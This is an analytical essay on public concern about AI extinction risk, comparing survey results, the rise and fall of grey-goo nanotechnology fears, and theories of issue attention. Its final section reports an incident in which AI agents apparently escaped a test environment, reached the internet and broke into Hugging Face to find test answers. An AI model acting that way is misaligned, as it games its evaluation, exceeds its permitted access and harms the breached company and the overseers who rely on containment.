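The political gap in concern about AI can depend on how a survey asks the question. When the Chicago Council asked people to choose the most concerning threat to humanity, 22% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats chose AI. The gap was much smaller when YouGov asked people in the same year to rate their concern about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned.

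Climate change explains much of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Respondents to the Chicago Council's survey could choose only one answer, and half of Democrats chose climate change, compared with just 9% of Republicans. Among people who chose something else, about 24% of Republicans (22 of 91 percentage points) and 14% of Democrats (7 of 50) chose AI, which reduces the ratio from about three to one to less than two to one. The remaining gap could reflect a real difference in concern about AI, or it could mean that Democrats who worry about AI are especially likely to worry even more about the climate.

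YouGov's August 2025 list shows the same pattern. AI was chosen by 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats, while climate change was chosen by 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Elsey and Moss noticed something similar in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI. They suspect that these voters had a choice left for AI because few of them used one on climate change. By September 2026, liberals were clearly more concerned about AI in YouGov's ratings, with 61% concerned compared with 44% of conservatives.

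Age differences are more consistent across the two question formats, so they are more likely to reflect people's views than the way the question was asked. Americans under 30 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to choose AI from the list in 2025 (21% and 11%) and to say they were concerned about it in the 2023 ratings (60% and 30%).

### The surveys of 2026

AI ranks higher in the newest surveys, although they mostly cover different harms. Chapman University in California has measured Americans' fears nearly every year since 2014. It surveyed 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April 2026, according to Gazzetta (2026), a Greek news site. Corrupt government officials were the most common fear, as usual, with 61.1% of respondents afraid or very afraid. Another world war came second at 58%, AI harming the political process third at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy seventh at 49.7%.

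AI ranked third among the fears in the survey, but Popular Science notes that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, is too large to establish the order of the third to tenth fears. The results for AI's effect on politics and for a loved one becoming seriously ill differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Many Americans already feared AI before it reached the top ten. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8% were afraid of AI replacing people at work. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the figure was 49.2%, too low for that year's top ten. In 2026, Chapman added several new questions about AI, and an AI-related fear ranked seventh at 49.7%. AI's rank improved partly because Chapman asked more questions about it and partly because some competing fears became less common. Fear of corrupt officials,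 for example, had dropped by eight points.

The survey lists several AI fears, so how AI compares with other hazards depends on which fear is used. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that Americans are more afraid of AI than of climate change. That is true of AI's effects on politics and the economy, but the fears of AI replacing people at work and harming personal relationships ranked just behind climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons. None of these AI fears is about extinction or machines that escape control, so the survey is poor evidence that Americans now rank AI among the great catastrophes.

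In the same survey, people who used AI at least once a week were less likely to fear its effect on politics (46%) than people who never used it (55%). In YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users were more concerned about AI ending humanity, by 63% to 37%. But the two surveys measured different fears, and people who used AI often just five months after ChatGPT appeared were an unusual group. Neither survey is good evidence that using AI makes people calmer or more afraid.

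A second ranking comes from the insurance company AXA, which asks people each year to rank "emerging" risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years (Claims Journal, *Climate, Geopolitical Conflict and Cyber Risks Top Concerns in Latest AXA Survey*, 2024). The 2025 edition covered 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries (Atlas Magazine, 2025). In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), AI rose from seventh to second place among the public, behind only climate change.

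AXA's category combines AI with "big data", so it can cover anything from privacy to mass unemployment. A horizon of five to ten years also favours a fast-changing technology over a rare event such as nuclear war. AI's second place in AXA's ranking and fifth place in the extinction polls can therefore both be accurate. People can expect AI to have a huge effect on society soon and still think something else is more likely to kill everyone.

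The AXA survey is unusual in also asking people whether they think the authorities are ready. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) found that the public was about as likely to think the authorities were ready for AI (33%) as for climate change (32%) or geopolitical tensions (33%).

The strongest recent result on extinction comes from a poll that covered no other hazards. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

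The question's wording and timing probably raised this total. "Eventually" sets no time limit, and "moderate risk" might mean 1% to one respondent and 30% to another. The poll also took place in a month when heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. Ambiguous wording is less likely to explain the 17% who chose "almost certain", since that phrase has a fairly clear meaning. But they weren't asked about nuclear war, and some might have called that almost certain too.

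Another poll shows how little such beliefs can affect people's priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. 27% of respondents said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, so only about one in 13 of those who thought it likely put AI in their top two.

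The other 12 may not care, as Jain's title suggests, or they may think that politicians can do nothing about extinction or that it will happen long after the next election. They may also have given the extinction answer without much thought. Rethink Priorities found a similar gap in April 2023, when 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI, although nearly half had recently told YouGov that they were concerned about it ending humanity. Stated concern about extinction seems to be a weak guide to what people usually think about.

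No pollster appears to have published a ranking of AI against other global catastrophes since September 2026. On 14 October YouGov asked Britons to choose the biggest threat to the United Kingdom from a list, but it did not ask about threats to humanity.

### What the lists leave out

None of these extinction polls lists nanotechnology, such as self-copying machines, as a possible threat. It is missing from YouGov's list of 11, which includes bees, zombies and aliens, from the Chicago Council's five threats, and from the six hazards in the RAND survey of American adults. Someone who thinks the public should worry more about nanotechnology therefore can't use these polls to measure how far public concern falls short.

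The omission of nanotechnology is still weak evidence that few people think about it. YouGov built its 2023 list partly from an earlier poll that asked people to describe in their own words what might cause extinction. Elsey and Moss based their categories on a pilot study and on the answers themselves. They had separate categories for aliens, overpopulation and underpopulation, but would have counted "nanobots" under technology in general, apparently because too few people gave such answers to need a separate category.

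This way of making lists tends to sustain itself, because a danger that nobody mentions doesn't get onto the list, and newspapers then have no poll results about it to print. AI avoided this in Britain because YouGov's list already included "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, when only 5% chose it, so YouGov could record the later increase. If concern about nanotechnology rose in the same way, most current polls would miss it. Friedman's survey of 100 risks did include nanotechnology, and respondents worried about it even less than about AI.

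Most lists also include only "a pandemic", without saying whether it is natural or engineered, and the distinction may matter a great deal to respondents. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 52.3% of Americans were afraid of biological warfare, slightly more than were afraid of AI taking people's jobs, while only 19.3% were afraid of catching seasonal flu. Flu is mild for most people, so this comparison can't show how much more people fear a disease when it is used as a weapon, but it suggests that an engineered pandemic could rank quite differently if it were listed separately.

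## What happened to the fear of nanotechnology?

In 2003, newspapers ran front-page stories about tiny machines that might turn the planet into grey goo, but polls about human extinction now omit nanotechnology. Nobody had built such a machine in 2003, and nobody has since. This makes nanotechnology the closest precedent for alarm about advanced AI, which people also feared before it existed. It also offers a test of the claim that people fear AI because they imagine a hostile mind, since grey goo has no mind.

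### Machines that copy themselves

The fear began with *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by Eric Drexler, the engineer whose later ideas about AI Boudry uses. Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build objects by placing molecules in exactly the right positions. The book promised production without pollution, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

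An assembler that can build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler illustrated this with a machine that floats in a bottle of chemicals and takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. If every copy does the same, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

number of machines after t seconds = 2^(t/1,000)

If the machines doubled in number every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. With unlimited chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then.

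The danger comes from machines that can copy themselves outside a container. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, by Freitas, quotes a passage in which Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce all living things to dust within days. Drexler called this outcome grey goo and wrote only two paragraphs and a note about it.

Drexler's replicators would do harm as weeds do, by using up what other living things need. Bostrom later made a similar argument about AI, but his machines, unlike Drexler's, can plan. Drexler, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also feared AI. In one sentence, he named both assemblers and "thinking machines" as basic threats to life on Earth.

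### From a magazine essay to the front page

The idea gained a respectable advocate in 2000, when Joy, a leading computer scientist, published his essay in *Wired*. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, with checks like those proposed for biological weapons. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called such checks impractical and doubted that a world of robots was possible within a lifetime, citing the "relative failure" of AI. At the time, a technology journalist could reasonably consider thinking machines and self-copying machines equally remote.

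In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy said that disaster could follow from good or bad intentions, or begin as an accident. He compared an escaped replicator to a flu that becomes a pandemic.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, portrayed nanotechnology as a predator rather than the weed Drexler had described. In University of Toronto Magazine's summary of the plot, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve, "infect" people and cause them to melt.

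Two months later the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* quotes the group's demand that molecular manufacturing "must not proceed", even in the laboratory. The group also worried about the toxicity of ordinary nanomaterials and wanted research to stop while scientists agreed on safety rules, according to Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*.

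Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, and the press learned that he was concerned. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) describes the resulting headlines about grey goo and points out that only four of *The Big Down*'s 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing. No laboratory discovery that year had brought grey goo any closer. The science journalist Roger Highfield observed in June 2003 that the popular media had ignored the earlier warnings until the prince took them up.

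The prince later denied ever using the expression "grey goo", writing in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that self-copying robots that devour the planet belonged in science fiction. He did want safety research to keep pace with commercial development, and complained that only about 5% of the European Union's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions.

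### Could anyone build an assembler?

While newspapers covered fears of grey goo, chemists argued about whether assemblers were possible. Drexler's main opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Their exchange of letters, which Baum introduced in a chemistry magazine in December 2003, is still the best-known debate on the subject.

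Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved in a chemical reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, he said, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which do much of the building inside living cells, don't use them either. His assembler would hold whole molecules and push them together, and their atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours as the molecules reacted.

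Smalley then pressed Drexler to choose between assemblers that worked in water and assemblers that didn't. He argued that assemblers working like enzymes would need water, and so could not make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Working without water would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler chose the version without water. He described a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, and argued that controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that molecules pushed together by a robot arm usually react in the wrong way, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

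The New Atlantis (2004) judged that Smalley and Drexler had talked past each other and settled nothing. Part of the trouble was that Smalley wanted Drexler to show him reactions that worked, while Drexler wanted Smalley to show that they couldn't. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler, which fits Smalley's view better. But this is weak evidence that assemblers are impossible, because Drexler had said that building them would take a large, coordinated engineering programme, and nothing on that scale seems to have happened.

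Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about the effects of this fear. Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology research, and he ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". His evidence was essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek" that pupils at schools near Houston had written before he gave a talk. Nearly half of the pupils who wrote the 30 best essays assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. But children who write prize-winning essays about nanotechnology are not representative of children in general.

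Drexler thought false reassurance was the greater danger because it might cause a backlash. He also did not want research to stop. He argued that because the technology could be abused, the United States and its allies had to develop it first, and he compared failing to do so to unilateral disarmament. People who warn about AI while building it sometimes reason the same way.

### Seven weeks in 2004

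On 9 June 2004 Drexler withdrew most of the original scenario. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need tiny machines that copy themselves. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that a factory full of nanoscale tools could make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But each tool would be fixed in place and depend on the factory for materials and power, so it would be inert if removed.

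Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free-living replicators, which would have to move around, find their own food and carry a complete set of instructions. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that nobody had much reason to build such a swarm, but they did not say it was impossible, and they wanted governments to prohibit anything like it. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding.

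Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, regretted the name "grey goo" more than the warning. He thought fewer people would have heard of the scenario if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had described a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of something modelled on biology. He believed the image of swarms had distracted people from the real danger, which was how people competing with each other would choose to use a powerful technology.

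Others set grey goo aside within weeks. ETC Group's *The Precautionary Prince II*, dated 10 July 2004, called it a red herring. The campaigners now preferred to warn about "green goo", meaning engineered combinations of living and non-living material, and about companies patenting the building blocks of nature. The prince's denial appeared on 11 July. On 29 July the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report, which judged self-copying machines too distant to concern regulators.

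Drexler thought self-replicating machines were unnecessary, the academies thought they were a remote prospect, and the prince thought they were fiction. None of this proved that grey goo was impossible, but in August 2004 it would have been hard to find a prominent person who still feared it.

### How many people were afraid?

Probably fewer people feared nanotechnology than the headlines suggested. The Royal Society's research, which the prince cited, found that only 29% of Britons recognised the word "nanotechnology", and that those who did were generally positive about it.

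Cobb and Macoubrie (2004), in *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, found Americans more hopeful than worried in a telephone survey of 1,536 adults, according to Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public*. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. They thought first of what other people might do with the technology, as people do with AI today.

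Three years later a poll reported by the Pew Charitable Trusts found that 6% of Americans had heard a lot about nanotechnology and 42% had heard nothing. The pollsters also read out a short description of possible benefits and risks. Among people who had heard nothing before the poll, the share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits then rose from 4% to 31%. Many of these people had no opinion until they heard the description, so the increase shows how easily a survey can create opinions on an unfamiliar subject more than it shows alarm.

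For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues surveyed 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanoscientists by post between May and July 2007, according to Technology Law Source's *New nano public opinion poll published in Nature Nanotechnology* (2007). The scientists expected more benefits than the public did, but they were also more worried about health and pollution. The figures for these two risks come from Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), and those for nanobots come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

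| Risk | Public | Nanoscientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to human health | 20% | More than 30% |
| New kinds of pollution | 15% | 20% |
| Nanobots | About 10% | About 5% |

Nanobots came last among all the risks in the survey for both scientists and the public. The scientists' greater concern about nanotechnology's health effects is also unusual. ASU News' *Nanotech's impacts worry scientists* contrasts this concern with views of nuclear power and genetically modified food, which scientists considered less risky than the public did.

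Another study from the same year found the more familiar pattern, with laypeople seeing more risk than experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* reports that Siegrist and colleagues surveyed 375 laypeople and 46 experts using the psychometric approach. Differences in both values and knowledge seemed to explain the gap. Both studies can be right, because experts may consider a technology safer overall and still worry more about a particular effect that they know nobody has studied. The second study's estimate of expert opinion is also less precise, since it surveyed only 46 experts.

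*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), by Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, describes an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. Some participants received balanced information about possible risks and benefits, and the others received none. Participants who received no information reacted to nanotechnology in much the same way, whatever their cultural values. Among those who did receive it, people with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to trust industry, saw more benefit, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more risk. So if nanotechnology had stayed in the news, the public might have split over it instead of becoming uniformly more frightened or more relaxed.

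The fear of nanotechnology did not stay in the news. SCIMEP's *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), from a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that 59% of respondents did not consider nanotechnology an important issue, and 22% did. Most (74%) were uninformed about it, and 62% answered at most one of three factual questions correctly. After more than a decade of research and products, most people were about as unfamiliar with the subject as before.

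### From runaway machines to dust

The debate shifted from nanobots to nanoparticles largely because nanoparticles already existed. By 2007 companies were selling golf clubs, tennis rackets and food containers made with nanotechnology. Toxicologists could test whether the particles in these products harmed cells or animals, but they had no self-replicating nanobots to test. Governments could also extend their existing laws on chemicals and workplace dust. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended controls on exposure to nanoparticles that ministers could put in place.

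Some people also had an interest in drawing attention away from grey goo. The ETC Group estimated that by mid-2004 governments were spending $5–6 billion a year on nanotechnology research, and Drexler complained that scientists had denied his original ideas to separate their own fields from grey goo. Campaigners were willing to focus on other risks as well. *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reports that on 9 July 2004 the ETC Group demanded a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles. Jim Thomas, one of its staff, argued that only a handful of studies had examined the particles' toxicity and that warning signs were appearing.

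That worry was well founded, since the scientists shared it, but it never became a popular cause. Only about 20% of the nanotechnology articles Scheufele examined dealt with safety or regulation. No disaster followed to put the subject back on front pages. The prince had quoted a retired Cambridge engineering professor who warned of an upset like thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960, but no known nanomaterial has had comparable effects. The word "nanoparticle" also covers thousands of materials, some harmful and some not, so there was no single danger to campaign against. Specialists took over the work and test one substance at a time.

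EU and US regulators also treat nanotechnology as a branch of chemical safety. Since January 2020, the EU's chemicals law has required companies to provide specific safety information about the nanoscale forms of substances they register. The US Environmental Protection Agency introduced a one-time reporting rule for nanoscale materials in 2017. No major country seems to have adopted the ban on self-copying nanomachines that Phoenix and Drexler wanted, perhaps because no such machines exist yet.

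Molecular manufacturing remains a proposal in late 2026, though parts of the route that Drexler described have advanced. He listed protein engineering among the fields that might lead to assemblers, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. The 2016 prize went to chemists for molecules with moving parts. But proteins generally work in water, and Smalley accepted that water-based nanotechnology was possible but thought it limited. Laboratories are still far from demonstrating a programmable factory that builds solid objects molecule by molecule and then builds another factory.

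### A test for the bias claim

The fear of grey goo shows that people can worry about a runaway technology without imagining it as an enemy or supposing that it wants anything. A replicator has no plans and does not know that humans exist. Drexler and Joy, who first took replicators seriously, accurately described them as something like weeds or germs, and their concern came from an argument about exponential growth.

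A defender of the bias claim could answer that grey goo frightened the wider public only after others had made it seem somewhat like an enemy. Crichton's swarms attack people, Smalley called the nanobot a "monster", and even the prince's denial mentioned robots that "devour our planet". Perhaps a plain account of runaway chemical reactions would have alarmed nobody. No experiment seems to have compared the two descriptions.

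In the survey by Scheufele and colleagues, nanobots were at the bottom of the public's list of worries, which suggests that people are not strongly inclined to fear anything that seems to act by itself. Yet the public was about twice as likely as the scientists to consider nanobots a risk, a difference of only about five percentage points, and was less worried than the scientists about health and pollution. This pattern would fit a slight bias towards agent-like dangers, but it might equally come from films and novels, or from the scientists knowing that nobody could build a nanobot.

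Later events seem more favourable to the sceptics. People became less alarmed about mindless goo and more alarmed about AI, as one would expect if minds hold people's attention. But the two technologies also differed in other ways that could explain the change.

| | Molecular manufacturing | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it seem to have a mind? | No | Yes |
| Progress since 2000 | No working assembler | Systems that hundreds of millions of people use |
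| View of leading figures | Drexler called grey goo obsolete | Heads of the main companies signed a warning about extinction |
| Reason to build the dangerous kind | Little, since fixed factories would work better | Strong, since customers pay for systems that work unsupervised |

Any of the last three differences could explain why AI stayed in the news and nanotechnology didn't. Two cases are too few to tell how much each contributed.

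Changes in concern about AI over time offer a little evidence about whether people worry because AI has advanced or because they can imagine a hostile machine. In Friedman's survey, which predates ChatGPT, people worried barely more about AI than about nanotechnology, despite decades of films about murderous computers. In YouGov's British polls, the share choosing robots or AI as a likely cause of extinction more than tripled between 2016 and 2023. The technology improved enormously in those years, while the idea of a hostile machine did not become much more familiar. This suggests that progress did more than that idea to increase concern, although people might have reacted less strongly to equal progress in a mindless technology.

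Settling the question would require either a mindless technology that advanced as fast as AI and seemed as dangerous, or an artificial mind that remained theoretical for decades while people were polled about it. Molecular manufacturing could still provide the first case. If a laboratory built a working molecular assembler next year and the public remained calm, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

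Grey goo is also poor evidence that alarms about future technology are usually false, though some people draw that lesson from it. Nobody has built free-living replicators, so the prediction that they would be catastrophic remains untested. Drexler stopped worrying about them mainly because he found a safer design that was also cheaper and more useful, so manufacturers would have no reason to choose the dangerous one. AI developers have no comparable alternative so far, because the ability to act for long periods without supervision is much of what they are trying to sell.

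## What makes public attention to a danger rise and fall?

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. An evolved tendency to fear hostile minds, if humans have one, can't explain this rise by itself because it would have been the same in both years, though it could make people react more strongly to some news than to other news. Older theories about public opinion attribute such changes to events, journalists and politicians.

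### Boredom, amplification and sudden events

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American concern about a problem goes through a cycle that has little to do with how bad the problem is. At first only some experts are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alerts the public, and politicians promise a solution. People gradually learn how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, often because many of them benefit from whatever causes it, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. They get discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, and by then a newer issue has usually caught their attention. The old problem still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began, because the agencies that governments set up when concern peaked tend to survive.

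Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They usually hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting. AI has the first two features so far, but new incidents keep it exciting. Grey goo fits the third better, since nothing happened after 2004 to revive interest in it.

Downs based his issue-attention cycle on impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or closed a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it, so government interest fell only partway back. But federal bodies can outlive public interest, so this result is weak evidence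 about how long people stay worried.

Another theory, set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), explains why a minor accident can cause great alarm. The paper compares society to a stereo receiver. As news of an event passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, each strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. Large amounts of information, disputes among experts, dramatic content and powerful symbols, such as a mushroom cloud, tend to increase alarm.

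Public attention also depends on what people think an event reveals about future danger, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people without alarming the country, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause much more alarm if people conclude that nobody fully understands the system and that worse accidents will follow. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power. The same process can also make people worry too little, as with smoking and indoor radon.

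This framework is easier to apply after an event than before it, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it could ever predict public reactions. They also rejected the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts. Evidence that journalists amplified a danger therefore doesn't show that people fear it too much.

Political scientists also study "focusing events", a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition by Thomas Birkland, one of its authors. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal possible harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such an event can lead to change by exposing a policy failure, which gives people who already wanted change a short time to press for it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example,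 Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also attract great attention but seldom change policy.

COVID-19 doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it spread over weeks and affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. A danger can therefore dominate the news without a single sudden event.

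### How much coverage does a disease get?

DeLeo and colleagues also counted stories in *The New York Times* from 1995 to August 2020 that named COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu in the headline or opening paragraphs. They found an average of 183 stories a quarter and compared the counts with the number of people who caught each disease.

An increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with more than four times as many news stories, while an increase of only 685 SARS cases was associated with about a third more. In Congress, about eight more human cases of bird flu were associated with roughly a third more mentions of the diseases in the record of debates.

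Coverage doesn't rise in proportion to the number of victims. That may be sensible, since eight cases of a new influenza could be the start of a pandemic, while doctors learn little from eight more cases of a familiar disease. The figures also show that a danger can get heavy news coverage without having a mind or seeming to have one.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count of articles or web searches about AI risk, so there is no good way to tell whether journalists give AI more space than pandemics.

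### Two shocks in Britain

British polls come closer to an experiment, because YouGov asked the same questions about the likely causes of human extinction before and after two major events. It asked them in 2016 and in January 2022, nearly two years after COVID-19 reached the country, and again after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. The figures are percentages, and some 2016 figures come from subtracting the reported changes.

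| Danger | Likely cause, 2016 | Likely cause, January 2022 | Likely cause, after the invasion | Government should plan for it, 2016 | Government should plan for it, January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 38 | 43 | 61 | 76 | 79 |
| Climate change | 31 | 42 | 41 | 75 | 81 |
| Pandemic | 27 | 30 | About 30 | 73 | 84 |

COVID-19 killed millions, but the share of Britons who told YouGov they considered a pandemic a likely cause of extinction rose by only three points, which is within the margin of error. Support for government planning rose by 11 points. These results are consistent because people had learned that a pandemic could do terrible damage and that humanity could survive one. The extinction question alone would give the false impression that COVID-19 had hardly changed anyone's mind. Fear of extinction may also have been higher in the spring of 2020 and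 faded before YouGov asked again.

The invasion had a much faster effect. Within weeks, the share choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points, while the shares for other causes hardly moved. Support for nuclear contingency plans rose by eight points to 87%.

Gilbert's theory would predict this difference, and people may overreact to a human enemy such as Vladimir Putin in a way they don't to a virus. But the two events also provided different evidence about extinction. A war involving a nuclear power made nuclear war more likely, whereas COVID-19 showed that humanity could survive a severe pandemic. A calm observer might have changed their mind in the same directions, though perhaps by less.

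Other changes in the British polls fit the enemy theory less well. Climate change has no enemy, yet the share of respondents choosing it rose by 11 points between 2016 and January 2022. Over the same period, support for planning against robots or AI rose from 27% to 43%, the largest increase for any danger. ChatGPT had not yet been released and no AI disaster had occurred, so concern can evidently build up without a focusing event.

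War also seems to have affected what Americans fear. In Chapman University's survey, fear of another world war rose from sixth place in 2025 to second in April 2026. Christopher Bader, one of the survey's leaders, linked the rise to events in the Middle East and the conflict with Iran, according to Gazzetta.

### AI from 2021 to June 2026

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) provides the best yearly record of how Americans feel about AI. It shows the percentage of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The last column comes from Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

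| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Aged 18–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 47 |
| 2026 (June) | 52 | 49 | 56 | 55 |

Nearly all of the overall increase in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in the following months thousands of people called for a pause in AI research and the heads of the main AI companies signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Yearly surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

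Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. Concern about extinction was also steady, at about 43% in both November 2023 and mid-2025. A YouGov survey that ended on 1 March 2026 found 41% of Americans concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, but this question was broader and could also cover nuclear weapons.

Downs wrote about attention, but these polls measure concern after an interviewer has brought up AI. Someone who stopped thinking about AI in the summer of 2023 could still have given the same answer in 2025, so attention could have fallen without the decline in measured concern that a simple reading of Downs would have predicted.

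The flat national average also hides changes within groups that cancelled each other out. Since 2023, concern has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among Democrats. It has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

### The escape and the resignations

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped a supposedly isolated test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. ABC News covered the disclosure on 22 July in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), and OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

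Nobody is known to have been hurt, but the incident closely resembles the small accident in an unfamiliar system that Kasperson and colleagues described. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by demanding mandatory safety tests.

Experts disputed what the incident showed. Matt Suiche, a security engineer quoted by Henrys, thought that similar break-ins were already possible with older models. In *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist argued that the agents had only done what they were told, which was to pass a test, and warned against attributing intentions to them. That is a fair objection to the word "rogue", but a program that does what it is told can still be dangerous, as Bostrom's pi program would be.

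Most of the September alarm came from warnings by people who had worked in AI rather than from the behavior of AI systems. Babel's *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни*, a Ukrainian account of these months, reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international limits on autonomous AI development. Early in September, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Two more former safety researchers then said that they too had left their companies out of fear.

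Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a post in favour of slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that companies should pace development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations "in conscience" among the events most likely to alarm the public, because people infer that managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted. The September polls fit that inference. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, 55% thought slowing down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

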